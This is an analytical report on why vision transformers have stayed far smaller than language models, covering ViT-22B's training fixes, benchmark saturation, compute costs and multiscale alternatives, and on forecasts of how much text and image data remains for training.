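When Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues enlarged the standard vision transformer, training broke down at about 8 billion parameters. The loss fell normally at first, then began to rise within 2,000 steps.

The problem was in attention, which turns scores for pairs of tokens into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores are ten times as large, the first token gets more than 99.99 percent of the weight. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores grew beyond 50,000, so each token took practically all its information from one other token. A small change in the queries and keys then has no effect until one score overtakes another, and the output jumps.

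Dehghani and colleagues cured this by normalising the queries and keys, a method they took from earlier work at Google. Attention becomes

softmax(LN(Q)·LN(K)ᵀ/√d)V

where LN rescales every query and key to a standard length. ViT-22B divides its width of 6,144 among 48 sets of queries and keys, so each vector has 128 numbers. Two such vectors of length √128 have a product of at most 128, and dividing by √128 leaves a score of at most 11.3. A learned factor can raise that limit, but the scores no longer grow with the length of the vectors.

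Normalisation also helped smaller models. Developers had been lowering the learning rate as vision transformers grew, from 0.001 to 0.0004 for ViT-Huge. With normalisation they could keep it at 0.001, and in tests on models up to the size of ViT-L, larger models benefited more.

To speed up training, ViT-22B also runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel instead of one after the other, which lets the hardware combine several matrix multiplications into one. This and a better way of dividing the work among chips helped ViT-22B reach 54.9 percent of its hardware's peak speed, compared with 44.0 percent for ViT-e.

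### What improved from ViT-e to ViT-22B?

The table gives the accuracy of linear probes, in percent. The last column is the share of ViT-e's errors that disappeared with ViT-22B.

| Test | ViT-L | ViT-G | ViT-e | ViT-22B | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.66 | 88.98 | 89.26 | 89.51 | 2% |
| ImageNet, corrected labels | 90.05 | 90.60 | 90.74 | 90.94 | 2% |
| ImageNet-v2 (newly collected photographs) | 78.57 | 81.32 | 82.51 | 83.15 | 4% |
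| ObjectNet (unusual settings) | 63.84 | 69.55 | 71.54 | 74.30 | 10% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled earlier models) | 67.96 | 78.79 | 81.56 | 83.80 | 12% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 89.92 | 91.74 | 94.33 | 94.27 | −1% |

Multiplying the parameter count by 5.5 raised accuracy on ImageNet by a quarter of a percentage point, or about 125 of the 50,000 test photographs. Accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A rose by about ten times as much.

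The results on other tasks were also uneven:

- **Distance.** On photographs from self-driving cars, the squared error fell by 26 percent with a simple decoder and by 12 percent with a more elaborate one.
- **Video.** Accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.0 percent on Kinetics 400, a set of clips of human actions, and from 43.6 to 44.9 percent on Moments in Time, a harder set.
- **Segmentation.** With only 1,200 training images, ViT-22B scored 44.7 on ADE20K, against 42.4 for ViT-G. With more training images the two models converged.
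- **Learning from a few examples.** Accuracy rose on many of 25 tasks but not on all. Dehghani and colleagues suspect that ViT-22B's longer vectors make it easier for a classifier to overfit.

ViT-22B also relied more on shape to identify objects than most vision models do. Researchers test this with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Most vision models rely on shape in 20 to 30 percent of their decisions, while people do so in 96 percent. A version of ViT-22B reached 87 percent, the highest figure then recorded for a vision model. Many of the other models also had far less training data, so size may not be the only reason.

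### Had the model stopped improving, or had the test?

ViT-22B seems to have improved on ViT-e in ways that ImageNet scores don't show. The clearest evidence comes from versions of both models that had further training on ImageNet at high resolution. ViT-22B scored 90.62 percent on ImageNet, slightly below ViT-e's 90.70. On ObjectNet, however, it scored 76.70 percent to ViT-e's 72.53, making 15 percent fewer errors.

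Flawed labels are part of the reason. *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined the ImageNet photographs that ViT-L recognised much better than the smaller ViT-B. Some showed rare forms of an object, such as a sculpture of a television. Others had more than one reasonable label, such as a bottle that could be lotion or a soap dispenser, or a scene with both an airship and a traffic light. On these ambiguous photographs, a larger model may score better only because it has memorised which label the dataset tends to use.

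Label errors can't fully explain the small gain, because it was just as small on the version of ImageNet with corrected labels. Most of the photographs still misclassified may be too hard or ambiguous for any model of this kind. Accuracy on ImageNet-R did not improve either.

The gains on the harder tests are also modest for such an increase in size, but they would not be unusual in language modelling. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts that 5.5 times as many parameters would lower loss on text by 12 percent. The comparison is rough, because text loss and ObjectNet errors are different quantities, but it gives no reason to think that vision transformers had hit a limit at 4 billion parameters.

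A flat ImageNet score could have discouraged developers from building larger encoders even if the models were still improving. The flat score is well established, but the idea that it influenced anyone's decision is an inference, and developers had other tests to look at.

### Did unstable training keep encoders small?

Instability may have put some developers off before 2023, but it is a poor explanation for why ViT-22B is still the largest published encoder. Google has published a fix, which is a small change to one formula. Vision researchers needed it at 8 billion parameters, and language models now use it routinely. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in language backbones that follow the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, and credits the ViT-22B work.

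Even before 2023, the limit was well above the size of most encoders, and about twice the size of ViT-e, which trained successfully.

### Is a large encoder too expensive to run?

An encoder processes every patch of every image, so the computation it needs rises with both its size and the image's resolution. By the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token, ViT-22B needs about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, around 50 times as many as SoViT-400m. At 1,008 by 1,008 pixels, which is more useful for reading small text, the photograph has 5,184 patches and the number of operations rises to 2.2 × 10¹⁴.

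Whether that is too much depends on the language model that receives the result. Suppose the encoder merges every four patches, so that the language model gets 1,296 image tokens:

| Language model | Operations to read the image tokens | ViT-22B's cost relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 12× |
| Kimi K3 (104 billion active) | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.8× |

An encoder like ViT-22B would require far too much compute for a small multimodal model. In Kimi K3, it would nearly double the compute needed to read an image and add none for text. Kimi K3's own encoder adds less than 2 percent to the compute for reading an image. Compute requirements therefore explain the small encoders in small models much better than those in the largest models.

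A separate encoder also delays the first word of the answer, because the language model can't start until the encoder finishes. Brown and colleagues measured this delay with 16 simultaneous requests on one processor. It grew with the size of the encoder, and it grew faster than when they put the same number of vision parameters inside the language model.

### More patches instead of more parameters

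Developers can also use extra compute to process an image in more detail. Shi and colleagues tested a way to do this without adding parameters. They enlarged a 224-pixel photograph to 448 pixels, cut it into four squares, and ran the same frozen encoder on each square and on the original. They then shrank the squares' features to the size of the original's and joined the two sets. A 672-pixel version adds nine more squares, so the encoder runs 14 times in all.

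Running a smaller model on an image at several scales saves parameters but little or no compute. A ViT-B run at all three scales uses roughly as many operations as ViT-H, which has seven times as many parameters. Enlarging a photograph adds no detail, so the larger models received no less visual information.

Shi and colleagues compared the two approaches for three families of encoders on classification, segmentation and distance estimation. In six of the nine cases, the smallest model run at several scales did better than larger models using similar compute. In two more, a ViT-L run at several scales about equalled the largest model. The largest model did better only on ImageNet classification with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. One family's ViT-H was easier to beat because it did worse than the same family's ViT-L on all three tasks, probably owing to a poor training recipe.

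The method also worked inside a multimodal model. With the language model fixed at 7 billion parameters, a ViT-L that processed images at several scales beat larger encoders on three groups of visual questions. The largest gain, about 6 points, was on questions about small details. Larger encoders sometimes made the answers worse.

A robot experiment in the same work is much weaker evidence because each model had only 16 trials. Extra scales raised a robot arm's success rate at picking up a cube by 19 percentage points, which is three more successes, and a larger encoder raised it by 6 points, which is one more.

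Shi and colleagues tested whether a small encoder with several image scales could learn everything a larger one does. They used a single linear formula to predict the larger model's features from the smaller one's, then compared the result with predictions from an even larger model. On new photographs, the small encoder recovered 96 to 100 percent as much information as the even larger model when the target was a ViT-L, but only 86 percent as much when it was a ViT-H. Small encoders may therefore become worse substitutes as the larger model grows, and none of these experiments came near 22 billion parameters.

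Part of the remaining difference came from adding the scales only after training. ViT-B reached 80.3 percent on ImageNet with one scale, 81.1 percent with a second added after training, and 82.4 percent when trained with both, compared with 81.6 percent for ViT-L with one scale.

Other work also suggests that resolution is a good use of compute. *MM1* (2024), a study of how to build multimodal models, found that image resolution mattered more than any other property of the encoder. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H, which doubles the parameters, usually improved performance by less than 1 percent.

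This is direct evidence for one reason encoders have stayed small. Language models have no close equivalent, because splitting a sentence into smaller pieces doesn't reveal finer detail.

### Large teachers and small students

A large encoder can be useful even if nobody deploys it, because smaller models can learn from its outputs, a process called distillation. Dehghani and colleagues used ViT-22B to label 500 altered versions of each ImageNet photograph, then trained smaller vision transformers to reproduce the probabilities it gave each category.

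| Student | Best earlier ImageNet accuracy | After distillation from ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (86 million parameters) | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| ViT-L (303 million parameters) | 88.5% | 89.6% |

The distilled ViT-B slightly outperformed an ordinary ViT-L with 3.5 times as many parameters. The distilled ViT-L scored within one percentage point of ViT-22B, which has about 70 times as many parameters and scored 90.4 percent at the same resolution.

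Distillation gives developers a good reason to use small encoders, and Meta also distilled DINOv3 into smaller models. But the results for ViT-22B's students are for ImageNet, the test on which size mattered least, so they don't show that the students kept ViT-22B's advantage on harder photographs. Distillation also doesn't explain why no one has published a larger teacher, since developers distil language models too and still train very large ones.

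### Which part of a multimodal model drives the gains?

When a vision encoder feeds a language model, developers can enlarge either part, and early evidence favoured enlarging the encoder. In *PaLI* (2022), replacing ViT-G with ViT-e added 2 billion parameters and raised the average score on seven tests by 3.2 points. Adding 12 billion parameters to the language model raised it by 3.1 points, so the gain per parameter was about six times as large for the encoder.

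*On the Performance of Multimodal Language Models* (2023) also found gains from replacing a 304-million-parameter encoder with a 1-billion-parameter one. The overall score for answering questions rose from 80.2 to 83.9, and the score for describing unfamiliar objects rose from 75 to 91. But accuracy on a spatial relations test fell from 52.7 to 50.2 percent.

A more systematic comparison gave a less favourable result. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bigger Encoders Always Better in Vision Large Models?*, combined four CLIP encoders with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They froze both parts and trained only the small network that connects them, on 1 to 10 million captioned images. The table gives the loss in predicting captions after training on 10 million (lower is better):

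| Encoder | 7-billion language model | 13-billion language model | Gain from the larger language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 2.023 | 1.937 | 0.086 |
| 304 million | 1.932 | 1.839 | 0.093 |
| 632 million | 1.886 | 1.814 | 0.072 |
| 1.01 billion | 1.909 | 1.820 | 0.089 |

Adding 218 million parameters to the smallest encoder helped about as much as adding 6 billion to the language model. Enlarging the encoder again, to 632 million parameters, helped at most about half as much, and the last increase slightly raised the loss. In a second set of runs, on lower-quality captions, the largest encoder did worse than the 632-million-parameter one at all ten dataset sizes. (The paper's text says the reverse, but its tables are clear.) The larger language model helped with every encoder.

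However, the last step is a weak test of size. The 1.01-billion-parameter encoder was hardly better than the 632-million-parameter one on ImageNet without further training, scoring 78.4 percent against 78.0 percent. Also, because both parts were frozen, the language model could not adapt to a better encoder.

*NaViL* avoided the second problem by training the encoder and language model together. It combined encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion parameters with language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion. Enlarging the language model lowered the loss steadily. Enlarging the encoder helped less and less, until doubling its size made almost no difference, though the encoder could grow further before reaching that point when the language model was larger. *NaViL* therefore concludes that the encoder should grow with the language model instead of staying the same size for all of them.

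Developers often keep the vision encoder the same size as the language model grows. According to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models have the same 400-million-parameter encoder whether the language part has 4 or 27 billion parameters. But not all developers agree that a small encoder is enough. InternVL3.5, a Chinese family of open models, switches from a 300-million-parameter encoder to a 6-billion-parameter one for its largest versions.

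### Bigger encoders or better ones?

How well an encoder is trained can matter more than its size. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) found that EVA-CLIP-5B did no better on four tests than a SigLIP encoder with about a tenth of the parameters. The paper suggests that the larger encoder had too little training and notes that open developers lacked a large, well-trained one. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that replacing CLIP's ViT-H with the same SigLIP encoder, which is smaller but scores 5 points higher on ImageNet, improved results on every test.

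This weakens the case against large encoders. If the available large ones were poorly trained, their disappointing results don't show what a well-trained one could do. It also suggests that developers see little benefit from large encoders because the existing ones are poorly trained, and so have no reason to train better ones.

The strongest evidence on the language side comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*. They connected 34 language models from seven families to the same type of encoder and gave them all the same visual training. They then condensed each language model's results on more than 200 text tests into one score, S, and fitted the formula

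accuracy = A·S + (B₀ − B₁·S)·ln D + P₀

where D is the amount of visual training data and the other letters are constants. The first term is what the language model brings with it. The second is what it gains from visual data, which shrinks as S rises if B₁ is positive, as it was here.

The formula matched average accuracy on 35 visual tests to within about 1.3 points. It predicted the early results of two 72-billion-parameter models to within 2 points, despite being fitted to models of up to 8 billion parameters. A better language model therefore reliably gives a better multimodal model, even when the encoder stays the same. But Li, Wang and colleagues did not vary the encoder's size, so their results can't show that a larger encoder would have helped less.

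The tests may favour the language model, because many of them require reasoning or knowledge. *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (2026), which changed only the language model, found that newer ones improved reasoning and instruction following but barely improved basic perception.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked for questions that models still got wrong with a larger language model or more image tokens. They tested 26 models on high-resolution images and followed each question through five model series. In 31 percent of these records, average accuracy stayed below 20 percent. The share was higher for reasoning (42 percent) than for perception (27 percent), so poor vision is unlikely to be the only cause. A better encoder might help with some of these questions, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

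These experiments support the view that most of the gains come from the language model once the encoder has several hundred million parameters. The main exception is *PaLI*, whose encoder still produced large gains at 4 billion parameters.

### Vision parameters outside the encoder

A small encoder doesn't mean that a model needs few parameters for vision. Brown and colleagues trained multimodal models from scratch with the same total compute and compared different places to put 400 million vision parameters. The language model had 1.7 billion. The scores are averages over 16 sets of visual questions:

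| Where the extra 400 million parameters went | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (no encoder) | 39.0 |
| Shared by text and images, across the whole language model | 38.6 to 38.8 |
| Shared by text and images, in its first 8 layers | 40.1 to 42.3 |
| A separate encoder | 44.4 |
| Vision-only parts in the language model's first 8 layers | 45.0 |
| Vision-only parts in its last 8 layers | 35.1 |

Extra parameters helped most when they were used only for images and placed early in the model. Adding shared parameters to the first 8 layers helped less, and enlarging the whole language model did not help. The vision-only parameters did not have to be in a separate encoder. In tests with language models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, a model with no vision-only parameters needed about three times as much compute to match one with an encoder.

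Brown and colleagues also found that training an encoder separately did little to improve the model that combined it with a language model. About six times as much separate training raised the encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4 to 84.4 percent, but the combined model answered visual questions best when the encoder's separate training was shortest. An encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did equally well. These results remove one of the main reasons to build a very large encoder by itself.

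*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) provides similar evidence. Processing images separately before combining them with text gave a lower loss on images, but the advantage shrank as models grew and did not improve results on practical tests.

These results help explain why standalone vision transformers stopped growing, but they come from models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Was there less demand for large vision models?

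A language model can be a product by itself, since people pay to have it write, translate or program, while a vision encoder produces vectors that are useful only as part of a larger system. Many uses of vision, such as cameras in cars or factories, also need fast results from cheap hardware. For these reasons, it would make sense for companies to spend less on encoders.

None of the studies above measures demand, though, and developers' spending doesn't show whether customers wanted less from vision or larger encoders brought smaller gains. Companies put far more compute into language models than into standalone vision models, but they would have done so in either case.

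## How much text and how many images are left to train on?

Language models are much closer to running out of human-written text than image encoders are to running out of images. One of the largest training runs disclosed in 2026 used 48 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the 300 trillion that researchers at Epoch AI estimate are available in public text. Google's largest image collection has 100 billion images, about 1 percent of the 10 trillion they estimate exist. Both estimates are very rough, and far fewer images have a human-made label or caption.

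### The forecasts of 2022

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected the size of the largest training datasets and the total amount of data in existence to estimate the year in which the first would reach the second. They projected dataset size in two ways, by extending past growth and by starting from forecasts of training compute. For the second, they assumed that the optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for text.

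One way to estimate the stock of text is to multiply the number of internet users by the words each writes in a year, then add up the years. Five billion users writing 50,000 words each would produce 250 trillion words a year. This was one of five methods, whose results ranged from 96 trillion words for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 146 quadrillion for all digitally recorded speech. The combined estimate was 741 trillion words, with a 90 percent interval from 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion. Reaching the upper end would require recording private messages, phone calls and meetings worldwide.

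They estimated the amount of high-quality text separately, from the number of digitised books, scientific papers and public computer programs. For images, they combined an outside estimate with their own count of pictures shared on social media and one frame per second of YouTube video.

| Stock | Size in 2022 | Exhausted if past growth continues | Exhausted if data grow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
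| High-quality text | 9 trillion words | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| All text | 741 trillion words | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 4.4 trillion | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. (The paper puts the low end of the image stock at 8.1 trillion, above its own median, which is probably a misprint for 0.81 trillion.)

High-quality text did not run out in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, three times the supposed total stock of high-quality text. The image forecast instead underestimated how fast datasets would grow. Villalobos and colleagues expected them to grow by 18 to 31 percent a year from 3 billion images, reaching at most 7 billion by 2025, but Google had a dataset of 100 billion by then.

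### The 2024 revision for text

The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) raised the estimate of usable text from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. One reason was that carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be better training data than books and papers, which made the stock of good text five times as large. The other was that models could train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the estimate by a further two to five.

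They also measured the web more directly, by estimating how many pages Google's search index contains. If a word occurs on one in 1,000 pages of a sample and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should have about 250 billion pages. That was the median estimate from 100 words, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that these pages contain about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed.

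Text that search engines can't reach, such as posts on Facebook, might double the stock. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use much private text, for legal reasons and because competing companies control it. Even if they did, the extra text would last only a couple of years at the rate datasets were growing.

The revised forecast gave an 80 percent chance that language models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a central estimate of 2028. The forecast assumed Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. At five times that ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at 100 times, until 2025.

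Developers could still make progress after that point by training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could improve models by at most as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited data, but that it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, with diminishing returns. They thought this approach could last three to six years.

### How much text are developers using in 2026?

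The figure of 48 trillion tokens comes from MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the first 26 trillion were text and the other 22 trillion mixed text with images, video and audio. The larger Pro version used only 30 trillion, nearly all in the text stage. According to Kili Technology, a training-data company, DeepSeek went from 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model to more than 32 trillion for V4.

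In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still described it as plausible that developers would exhaust public text before 2027. That date now looks too early. MiMo's corpus, even with its images and audio included, is less than half the low estimate of the stock, which is 100 trillion tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have used more without disclosing it.

The next table shows when a corpus of 48 trillion tokens in October 2026 would grow as large as the stock, at two rates of growth. The higher rate comes from the 2024 forecast, and the lower one is the rate at which the largest text corpora grew between 2016 and 2024.

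| Usable stock | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2027 | 2028 |
| 300 trillion | 2028 | 2030 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2030 | 2033 |

A tenfold difference in the stock changes the date it runs out by only three to five years, because use grows exponentially. Recent growth has been slower than the rate in either column. MiMo was trained on 48 trillion tokens, a third more than the 36 trillion used for Qwen3 a year and a half earlier.

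High-quality text may become scarce well before text in general does. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's model, described high-quality human data as increasingly limited and gave this as a reason to learn more from each token. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the next stage of training, for the model's successor, used about 15 trillion further tokens of text and images together, which is no larger than K2's text corpus.

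### What is a second reading worth?

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts repeated passes, so it depends on how much a model learns from text it has already seen. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) extended Hoffmann's law to repeated text and found that a few passes were nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit approached a ceiling. Four passes became a common rule of thumb. In the paper's formula, the ceiling was the same multiple of the corpus for every model.

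Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the ceiling falls as models grow. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion unique tokens, with up to 120 billion more from repetition or paraphrasing, and fitted the law

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

This is Hoffmann's formula with one addition. D is the number of unique tokens, D′ the number of repeated ones, and η the value of a repeated token compared with a new one, from 0 to 1. For r extra passes through the text,

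η = (R/r)(1 − e^(−r/R))

where R is the ceiling. However long training continues, repetition can never be worth more than R times the original text. The fitted value of R shrinks as the model gets larger, roughly as N^(−0.41), and also as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises.

At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fitted constants give the following amounts of new text that repeated training would be worth, as multiples of the original corpus:

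| Total passes | 600 million parameters | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The third and fourth passes add almost nothing for the largest model. But only the first column is within the range of the experiments, and the last is an extrapolation of more than a hundredfold. Qin and colleagues tested a shorter extrapolation by fitting the law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and using it to predict the losses of models up to 20 times as large. The typical error was about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent on the runs used for fitting.

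If the last column is right, the 2024 estimate of usable text is too high for large models. It includes a factor of two to five for repetition, and using 1.6 instead gives about 100 to 240 trillion tokens. If the total is 100 trillion and use grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the text would run out about 15 months sooner.

The same law may not apply to images. In a collection full of near-duplicates, a model sees repeated content even on the first pass. Google trained SoViT-400m on about 13 passes through its photographs, and Barseghyan and colleagues found that for some image collections, many passes through a small sample worked better than one pass through everything.

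### What has synthetic text changed?

Synthetic text is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. The simplest kind rewords existing documents. Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for instance as a table or a list of questions and answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, these paraphrases helped more than plain repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, but less for models above about 190 million. Extrapolating, Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion or more parameters.

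This result is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm for synthetic data elsewhere. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rewording web pages made training about three times as fast, and another in which a mixture with about 30 percent reworded text made it five to ten times as fast. Part of the explanation may be that training can reach a given loss sooner without reaching a lower loss in the end. Qin and colleagues also used a small paraphrasing model, and a stronger one might add knowledge that the original document lacked.

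Synthetic text is more clearly useful where a computer can check it. A model can write a thousand solutions to a programming problem, and the developer can keep only those that pass the tests. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason this way, needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to produce trillions of tokens of training text. Compute and good problems are the scarce inputs for this kind of training.

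Generating synthetic training text need not take a prohibitive amount of compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of an existing one and, following Hoffmann's rule, √10, or 3.2, times the parameters. The old model, with N parameters, generates the training text. If it reasons step by step at ten times the usual length, it uses 10 × 2N = 20N operations per token of finished text. Training the new model takes 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N operations per token, so generating the text would roughly double the total compute. The calculation assumes that longer reasoning raises the quality of the text to the new model's level, which nobody had shown for large-scale pretraining when Epoch AI published the example.

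When synthetic text can't be reliably checked, a model's mistakes can pass into the next model's training data, and successive models may get worse. Answers in mathematics and programming can often be checked, so synthetic text has made the supply of human text a much weaker limit in those fields. It is less clear that it has done so elsewhere, such as for facts about the world that no one has written down.

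### Images and video in text tokens

Language models can also learn from images and video, so Epoch AI has tried to express the stock of both in text tokens. It counts about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At its central estimate of 22 tokens per image or second of video, these come to roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as much as all the text on the indexed web.

The rate comes from an image encoder that compresses a picture into 32 tokens, adjusted for its smaller vocabulary. Epoch AI considers anything from 2 to 290 tokens possible, and Chameleon, a multimodal model from Meta, uses 1,024. The share of pictures worth training on is just as uncertain. The table gives the total in trillions of tokens:

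| Tokens per image or second | All useful | 20% useful | 1% useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 22 | 440 | 88 | 4.4 |
| 290 | 5,800 | 1,160 | 58 |
| 1,024 | 20,480 | 4,096 | 205 |

A share of 20 percent is close to what strict filters leave of web text. A share of 1 percent is close to the 1.3 percent of images that Fan and colleagues kept to get the largest improvement in how well their encoder read charts and documents. The bottom row is the least meaningful because a finer encoding adds tokens but no images.

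Epoch AI's high estimate for text and visual data together is about 20 quadrillion tokens. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and adds 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion. It assumes that this stock doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80 percent, and that models make ten passes through the rest. Ten passes would be worth far less than ten times the data to a large language model, according to the law of Qin and colleagues.

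### Is visual data nearly unlimited?

Epoch AI's publications differ on how much non-text data would help. In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not meaningfully delay the point at which data runs out. Two months later, Epoch AI wrote that images and video might each contribute as much as text. By September 2025, it thought that non-text data might increase the stock tenfold or more.

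Some of the disagreement is over how to count. For video, Villalobos and colleagues started with YouTube, which receives about a trillion seconds of video a year. They assumed ten years at this rate and 30 tokens per second, which comes to 300 trillion tokens, although they reported 100 trillion. Since YouTube carries 7 percent of internet traffic, they then divided by 0.07 to estimate all online video, which raises the figure about 14-fold. But Epoch AI used the same 7 percent to argue that the total is probably not much larger than the amount on YouTube.

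The image count is also generous, because it includes roughly all the photographs people have taken in ten years, many of which exist only on their owners' phones.

Estimates of the stock of data differ more than the conclusions drawn from them. If the amount used for training grows 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock postpones exhaustion by less than ten months, and a tenfold increase postpones it by about two and a half years. Even if visual data is as plentiful as text, or much more so, it may therefore not change a forecast for language models by much, and it would help only if it improved the abilities that developers want. It is not known whether training on video makes a model better at reasoning or writing, and Epoch AI notes that there has been little research on this.

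It would be easy to produce more visual data, unlike text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about 1,000 times as much video as the web contains. Most of this footage would probably show static scenes, such as empty rooms and parked cars.

### Labels, captions and raw images

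For vision transformers, the limit depends on what has to come with each picture.

Human labels ran short first. If a person needs five seconds to label a photograph, labelling a billion would take about 700 working years, and labelling all 10 trillion would take about 7 million. Larger collections therefore rely on weak labels.

The supply of captions depends on how many pictures people publish with text. Epoch AI's estimates don't count these pictures separately, but the size of Google's index gives a rough idea of their number. Google's 100 billion image-text pairs amount to one for every two and a half pages in the index. Many pages have several pictures, so the supply is probably larger than 100 billion, but unlikely to be hundreds of times larger.

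Self-supervised methods such as DINO can train on any raw images or video, without labels or captions. The main constraints are access, duplication and the work of selecting useful data.

Multimodal models can label or describe any raw image, so the supply of labelled and captioned images is no longer clearly separate from the supply of raw ones. A model with 7 billion parameters that reads each image as 256 tokens and writes a 50-token caption would use about 4.3 × 10¹² operations per image, at 2 operations per parameter per token. Captioning 10 trillion images would then take 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A large company could afford this, but the captions can contain only what the model recognises. Human captions often give details such as the exact model of a car, so they could stay valuable even when machine-made captions are plentiful.

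### Which family reaches a limit first?

Developers of vision models reached the limit of human labelling more than a decade ago and found ways around it. Language models will probably run out of human-written text before vision models run out of images. This would happen around 2028 to 2030 if the usable stock of text is 300 trillion tokens and corpora grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 a year. The date could be far later if corpora keep growing as slowly as they have since Qwen3, and it could stop mattering if synthetic text replaces much of the human-written text.

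Image datasets, including those with captions, have also grown fast, by a factor of 2.1 a year since 2017. At that rate, they would grow from the 100 billion images Google used in 2025 to 10 trillion by about 2031. But there is little sign that encoders need so many. Even under SoViT's law, which favours data over parameters, using 100 times as much compute would require only 16 times as many images, or 1.6 trillion.

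The ranking also depends on a fair share of those pictures being useful. If only 1 percent of the 10 trillion were useful, the stock would be 100 billion, no more than Google has already collected.

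## What can a forecaster infer from comparing the two?

Early in 2023, a forecaster could have extrapolated from the growth between the first large vision transformer and the newest one. ViT-Huge had 632 million parameters in October 2020, and ViT-22B had 21.7 billion 28 months later, a 34-fold increase, or about 4.6 times a year. Another 46 months at that rate would have produced an image encoder with about 7 trillion parameters by December 2026, more than twice the size of Kimi K3. The largest published encoder is still ViT-22B, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of more than 300.

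The result depends heavily on which two models the forecaster picks:

| Line drawn through | Growth per year | Parameters implied for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge and ViT-e | 2.6× | 220 billion |
| ViT-Huge and ViT-22B | 4.6× | 7 trillion |
| ViT-e and ViT-22B | 61× | 160,000 trillion |
| GPT-1 and GPT-3 | 45× | 1.4 × 10²² |

The last row shows that the problem also occurs outside vision. One unusually large model at the end of a short trend can change the forecast more than thirtyfold.

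A rough estimate of training compute would have exposed the error in 2023. If the 7-trillion-parameter encoder had processed as many tokens per parameter as ViT-22B, training it would have taken about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 16,000 times the compute used to train Minerva, then the largest language model in Epoch AI's data, and more than 80 times the later estimate for Grok 4. The encoder would also have had to process nearly 4 trillion images, or about a thousand passes through Google's 4 billion.

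Developers keep adding parameters only while they expect the next increase to be worth its cost and have no cheaper way to get the same result. Developers of vision encoders did have cheaper ways, including higher resolution, better data and distillation. To forecast model size, a forecaster therefore needs to estimate the costs and benefits of extra parameters, which can't be done by extrapolating from past sizes alone.

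### Does a small vision model mean untapped capability?

Image encoders are small, and multimodal models still misread pictures that almost any adult understands. These two facts alone don't show that larger encoders would bring large gains.

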